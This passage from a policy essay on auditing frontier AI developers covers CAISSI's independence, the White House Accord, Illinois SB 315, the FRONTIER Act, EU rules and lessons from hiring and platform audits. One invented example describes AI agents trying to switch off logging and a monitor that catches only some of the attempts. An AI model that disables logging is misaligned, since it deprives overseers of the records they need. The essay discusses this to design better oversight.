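Auditors are also scarce. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) presents the objection that Illinois has required audits from a profession that doesn't exist. If only three organisations can do the work, a regulator will hesitate to suspend one of them. Temporary licences for narrow subjects, such as biological risks, would let new auditors start before they can examine a whole company.

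The table compares the main candidates as of early December 2026.

| Candidate | Status | Who writes the rules | Who checks the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | In use since July 2025 | International standards committee | Accreditation bodies |
| AEF-1 | In use since December 2025 | Evaluators | The evaluator itself, and critics who read its checklist |
| Audit standards board | Proposal | A board with several interests represented | Undecided |
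| California's verifiers | Law takes effect on 1 January | State agency, with advice from working groups | State agency |
| Industry standards body | Under discussion in September | Developers | Undecided |
| Federal centre (CAISSI) | Tests models, but does not license auditors | Federal government | Would need new powers |

### The independence of CAISSI

A federal inspector could cover the whole country and might have access to classified information about threats. The obvious candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests advanced models for the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently.

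The centre's independence came into question in the autumn of 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

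In November, two former officials said staff at the US centre for AI safety had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The centre had no permanent head. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began to ask why.

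Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, would pay for only a few audits at the higher assurance levels.

The end of publication is more worrying than the new reporting line, which doesn't prove that anyone has changed a finding. Without publication, outsiders would struggle to notice if someone did. The PCAOB has also come under political pressure, but the law requires it to publish, so its critics could at least see the sudden fall in deficiencies and ask about it.

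If Congress wants CAISSI to inspect auditors, it should first require the centre to publish its findings, give its head a fixed term and protect its budget from officials who dislike a result. Without these protections, a second inspector outside the president's control, such as a state agency, would be a valuable check on CAISSI.

The evaluators could begin sooner. Each member of the Forum could let another member, chosen by lot, redo a small sample of every audit and publish the result. This resembles the peer review that Andersen passed, and members might still go easy on one another. Choosing the reviewer by lot would make it harder to trade favours, and publishing the rechecked samples would let outsiders see whether the reviewers had done the work.

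## Legal duties to be audited and what findings lead to

Even an audit that an inspector has rechecked protects nobody if the developer can ignore its findings. METR, for example, could only report that OpenAI had not implemented nine of its recommendations on gpt-oss. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) argues that disclosures are valuable mainly when they contribute to accountability.

### What can follow a bad finding

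A bad finding can have six main consequences:

- **Repair.** The developer fixes the problem. This is usually the fastest remedy, but the developer decides what counts as fixed unless the auditors test again.
- **A report to the board.** Directors can overrule managers who want to launch on time. They also answer to shareholders who may lose money from a delay.
- **A delayed or restricted release.** This protects customers, but not against a model that the company already uses internally.
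- **Loss of insurance or customers.** An insurer can raise its price or refuse cover, and a bank can buy from someone else. Both first have to learn of the finding.
- **A regulator's order.** This can stop a developer that refuses to act, but it requires a law and officials who understand the report.
- **Liability.** People whom the system harms can use the report as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. By then the harm has happened.

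Liability can also discourage audits. A written warning from an auditor makes negligence easier to prove, so a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer a narrow audit or none at all. A legal duty to commission audits and publish the results would remove most of that choice.

### The White House Accord

The leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The two-page document describes four layers of control:

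1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

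On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

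The dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish any work. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so some auditors may sign contracts without knowing which standards they will audit against. This could be useful if auditors get to criticise the draft standards, but it could also let a company write standards that it already meets.

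Because the accord does not define auditors' qualifications or independence, a firm might help design a company's controls and then assess them, as Desai points out. The four layers also include no duty to publish, so a company could keep its promise with a report that only its directors read.

Nobody can fine a company for breaking the accord. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding", according to Mascellino, while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". The accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. For now, the main penalty is embarrassment, which depends on outsiders learning what the auditor found.

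### What the laws require

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose no such duty. Under both laws, developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical in most other respects.

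The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would create a national duty to be audited. In the European Union, developers can voluntarily follow the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

The table compares the audit or outside-evaluation terms. The American measures cover models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

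| Measure | Who must be audited | By whom | How often | What the developer publishes | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Yearly | A summary and a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
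| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers (bill) | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | As in Illinois | Yearly | As in Illinois | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers (bill) | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | A verification organisation with a federal licence | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | As in Illinois | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
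| California SB 53 (in force) | Nobody | — | — | Its own safety framework, and reports that say how far it used outside evaluators | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody | — | — | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice (in use) | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Qualified independent evaluators | As part of a model's full risk assessment, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

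The EU code lets a signatory skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help more evaluators enter the field.

SB 53's reporting rules are also narrow. They did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, as Goyal and colleagues note.

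The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported a push for the committee to take it up in September. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills in its title had reached the House floor by mid-September.

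The bill could replace the state audits if it passed. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a ban on new state obligations in this area and says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. One national audit would be cheaper for developers than several slightly different ones, but it would leave no second regulator to notice if the federal one became lax.

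### Auditing a company against its own promises

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is weaker than it first appears. In the version the state Senate passed, the auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's requirements. The main requirement is to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity and internal use, but the developer sets the thresholds. An auditor who finds a threshold far too lax has no clear duty to report it.

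The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the same kind of compliance audit for large developers. For very large ones, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate. The government would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

In the earlier invented example, a company's monitor was supposed to flag at least 85% of its agents' attempts to switch off logging. Auditors found that it flagged 74% and was off on three of eleven internal services.

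- Under the accord, the auditor would tell the board committee, and the directors would decide what to do.
- In Illinois, the result would depend on what the company had promised. If its framework gave the 85% figure, the auditor would report a deviation, and the attorney general could sue. If the framework promised only "appropriate monitoring", the company might pass.
- Under the FRONTIER Act's rules for very large developers, the verifier could call the monitoring inadequate whatever the framework said.
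- The EU code's terms on outside evaluation concern tests of models, so an evaluator might never examine the monitor. The developer would still have to describe its safeguards to the EU's AI Office, which can demand information and order changes.

The bill defines adequate protection as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier's broader task would therefore include deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is not a technical question. The regulations could solve this by setting numerical limits on risk and leaving the verifier to check whether the developer stays within them.

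Both texts bar a financial interest between auditor and developer, as well as payments that depend on the audit's results. Neither defines "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether a commercial partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would count. Applicants for a federal licence would also have to show that they are independent of the AI industry as a whole.

### From a finding to an order

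The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for dealing with a very large developer's bad result:

1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so managers can't hold it back from the government.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
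4. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes the redacted report.

If the Under Secretary or a participating attorney general thinks a redaction removes too much, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it against the full text. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce doesn't provide for outside review of redactions. The bill also gives verifiers a right to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, while OpenAI's current evaluators have to ask for access.

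The bill leaves a gap after the fourth step. The daily fines apply to a developer that refuses access, misses a deadline or misleads the government, but it is unclear whether they apply to one that truthfully answers that it will ignore the verifier's advice. The Under Secretary could close this gap through the regulations the bill calls for on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

Without such regulations, the next step up is an emergency order. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, including its development and internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewing a final order requires a new finding, and wilful violations are crimes.

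A catastrophic risk means a material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A monitor that misses a quarter of attempts would probably not qualify on its own. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm in many separate conversations would probably not qualify either, however many users it harmed in total.

The bill also puts unusual pressure on verifiers. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to report weaknesses and recommend fixes. In return, they would be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes, but not if their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity should make it easier to recruit verifiers,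 but it leaves loss of the licence as almost the only penalty for carelessness.

### Whether the fines are large enough

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, and fixing a fault would mean pausing a product for 30 days at a cost of $50 million. The table gives the largest fine for a single violation that lasts those 30 days.

| Rule | Largest fine | Compared with the cost of the pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
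| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 2% |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation | $30 million | 60% |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $300 million | 600% |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 600% |

A company that cared only about money would break the Illinois rule even if it were certain to be caught. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so people outside government can't sue under it even if that office is too busy to act. But companies also care about their reputations, and a public lawsuit could cost them far more than $1 million in lost sales. Still, a fine that grows with revenue or time deters companies better than a fixed one.

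If a regulator pursued only one violation in ten, the expected fine for an ordinary violation of the FRONTIER Act would fall from $30 million to $3 million.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and the results are discouraging. The law applies to employers that use software to substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the audit online.

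The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no action after a poor result. The employer can post the 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for these summaries. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give job applicants.

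The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover them because a person had enough say in their decisions. Each employer makes that judgement itself, and outsiders can't see how it uses the software. A missing report could therefore mean either that the employer is exempt or that it is ignoring its duty, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Employers also had a reason not to publish, since a poor ratio could help someone sue them.

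In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law. The department mostly waited for complaints and received only two in about two years. Applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, so they are unlikely to complain. The department also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases.

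New York's experience suggests several ways to improve audit laws for frontier AI. A public register of companies required to be audited would let outsiders check whether a company is exempt or failing to comply. The FRONTIER Act would create one for large developers. Regulators should look for missing reports themselves, and the law should specify what happens after a bad result. Compliance should also be easier to monitor in frontier AI, because a regulator has to watch only a few developers rather than thousands of employers.

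### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer precedent for auditing large technology companies. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers their duties under the Act, including assessing and reducing risks to society, such as harm to children or elections.

For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. After a negative conclusion, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt a plan for carrying them out or explain why it won't. It must publish the audit report and this plan. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

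The first reports appeared in late 2024. They included many favourable conclusions but also negative ones about particular duties, so paid auditors were willing to criticise their clients in public, which is better than the old system in Gujarat.

The reports had serious weaknesses, though. Some auditors declined to reach conclusions about duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the duties readers most wanted to know about. The Act also leaves largely open how far a platform must reduce a risk, and auditors relied heavily on benchmarks that the platforms supplied. An auditor can confirm that a platform held its risk meetings and wrote its assessment without learning whether teenagers became safer. The platforms also choose their own auditors.

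The Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025, after its own two-year investigation. The yearly audits may have led some platforms to fix problems, either before the auditors arrived or on their advice, but they did not replace a regulator that could investigate and punish.

### The charge of audit-washing

Critics call the misuse of weak audits "audit-washing". NTIA traces the term to a German Marshall Fund think tank report by Goodman and Tréhu, who used it for weak criteria that misrepresent a system's performance or risk. According to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices*, they argued that a poorly designed audit could deflect attention from harms or even excuse them. They objected that companies either assessed themselves or had outsiders judge them against the companies' own goals.

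The audit in Illinois partly fits that description, because the developer writes the framework. The accord fits it better, because the companies will set their own minimum standards and can choose auditors on their own terms. False assurance can do more harm than none, because a hospital that sees an auditor's name may skip the careful testing it might have done if it knew nobody had audited the system.

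Others reply that auditing has to start before anyone knows how to do it well, because auditors learn which records to ask for by trial and error, and companies start to keep better records once they expect to be asked for them. Commenters to NTIA disagreed about whether independent audits were possible without agreed criteria. Despite the risk of box-ticking, NTIA recommended requiring audits of high-risk systems where regulators have the authority, along with government support for independent evaluators. It thought audits should at least be able to check a company's claims about performance, limitations and governance.

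The reply is persuasive only if people can learn from the early audits. The 18 reports in New York gave auditors little practice and the public little material to criticise. Early AI auditors should therefore publish their methods and avoid a general verdict of "safe". A modest audit, which confirms only that a company ran the tests it described, isn't audit-washing.

### Compulsory or voluntary audits

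Compulsory audits cover companies that would not volunteer for one. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the accord's signatories, and Meta declined to sign the EU code when it appeared in 2025. The AI Act still binds Meta, which must show compliance in another way. Compulsory audits also remove the disadvantage of being the only company to pay for an audit. State laws can have a wide effect too. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

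Voluntary audits can start sooner and go deeper than legally required ones. METR was working inside Anthropic within weeks of Amodei's essay. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If everyone used the full time, the hiring deadline would fall about 18 months after the bill became law, and the first report could come six months later.

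A legal minimum can also discourage developers from allowing deeper audits. A developer that now lets evaluators read its training records may stop doing so if the law requires only a check of its framework. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by letting a deeper voluntary audit count towards the legal duty, provided the auditor meets the same rules on independence and publication.

#### Cost

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit at the lowest level of assurance would cost $300,000–600,000, which is about 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue. The smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's large tier might have only about $17 million in annual revenue, so the same audit would cost 2–4% of its revenue. But that company could afford the audit, since it would be spending more than $300 million a year on AI.

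The thresholds therefore spare most small firms from audits, but they also leave some dangerous work unaudited. A start-up could fine-tune an open model to design toxins without coming near the thresholds. Desai wants assurance to be practical for smaller developers, with demands that match the risk. A short audit of one dangerous ability would suit such a company better than a full audit or none.

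#### Rules that age

Any test that lawmakers write into a statute will be out of date before they can amend it. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law. Verifiers would have to explain how their methods will keep up, and could lose their licences if those methods became obsolete. They would also have to report within seven days if an earlier favourable finding no longer held. Yearly audits lack these safeguards. In the earlier example, where a fourfold safety margin lasted eight months, yearly audits would leave at least four months of every year without a current finding.

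The bill's thresholds could become too high over time, because the Under Secretary may raise them but not lower them. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. A new company could then build it without having to be audited.

Flexible rules also need capable officials to apply them. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises the bill on this point. This is a serious problem because the Under Secretary would have to judge verifiers' methods, settle disputes over redactions and advise on emergency orders.

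Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that oversight begins too late if no one kept records as events happened. An auditor who arrives a year later can't test a checkpoint that the company has deleted. A duty to keep checkpoints, monitoring logs and release decisions could start at once, before the government licenses any verifiers, and would make later audits more useful.

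Before standards mature, lawmakers could require audits of facts that outsiders can already check, such as whether the developer ran its promised tests and whether its monitors cover every internal service. If an audit finds a problem, the law could require the developer to fix it by a fixed date and the auditor to retest. Judgements about whether a whole company is safe enough could remain advisory until auditors have shown, on models with planted flaws, how often they get such judgements right.
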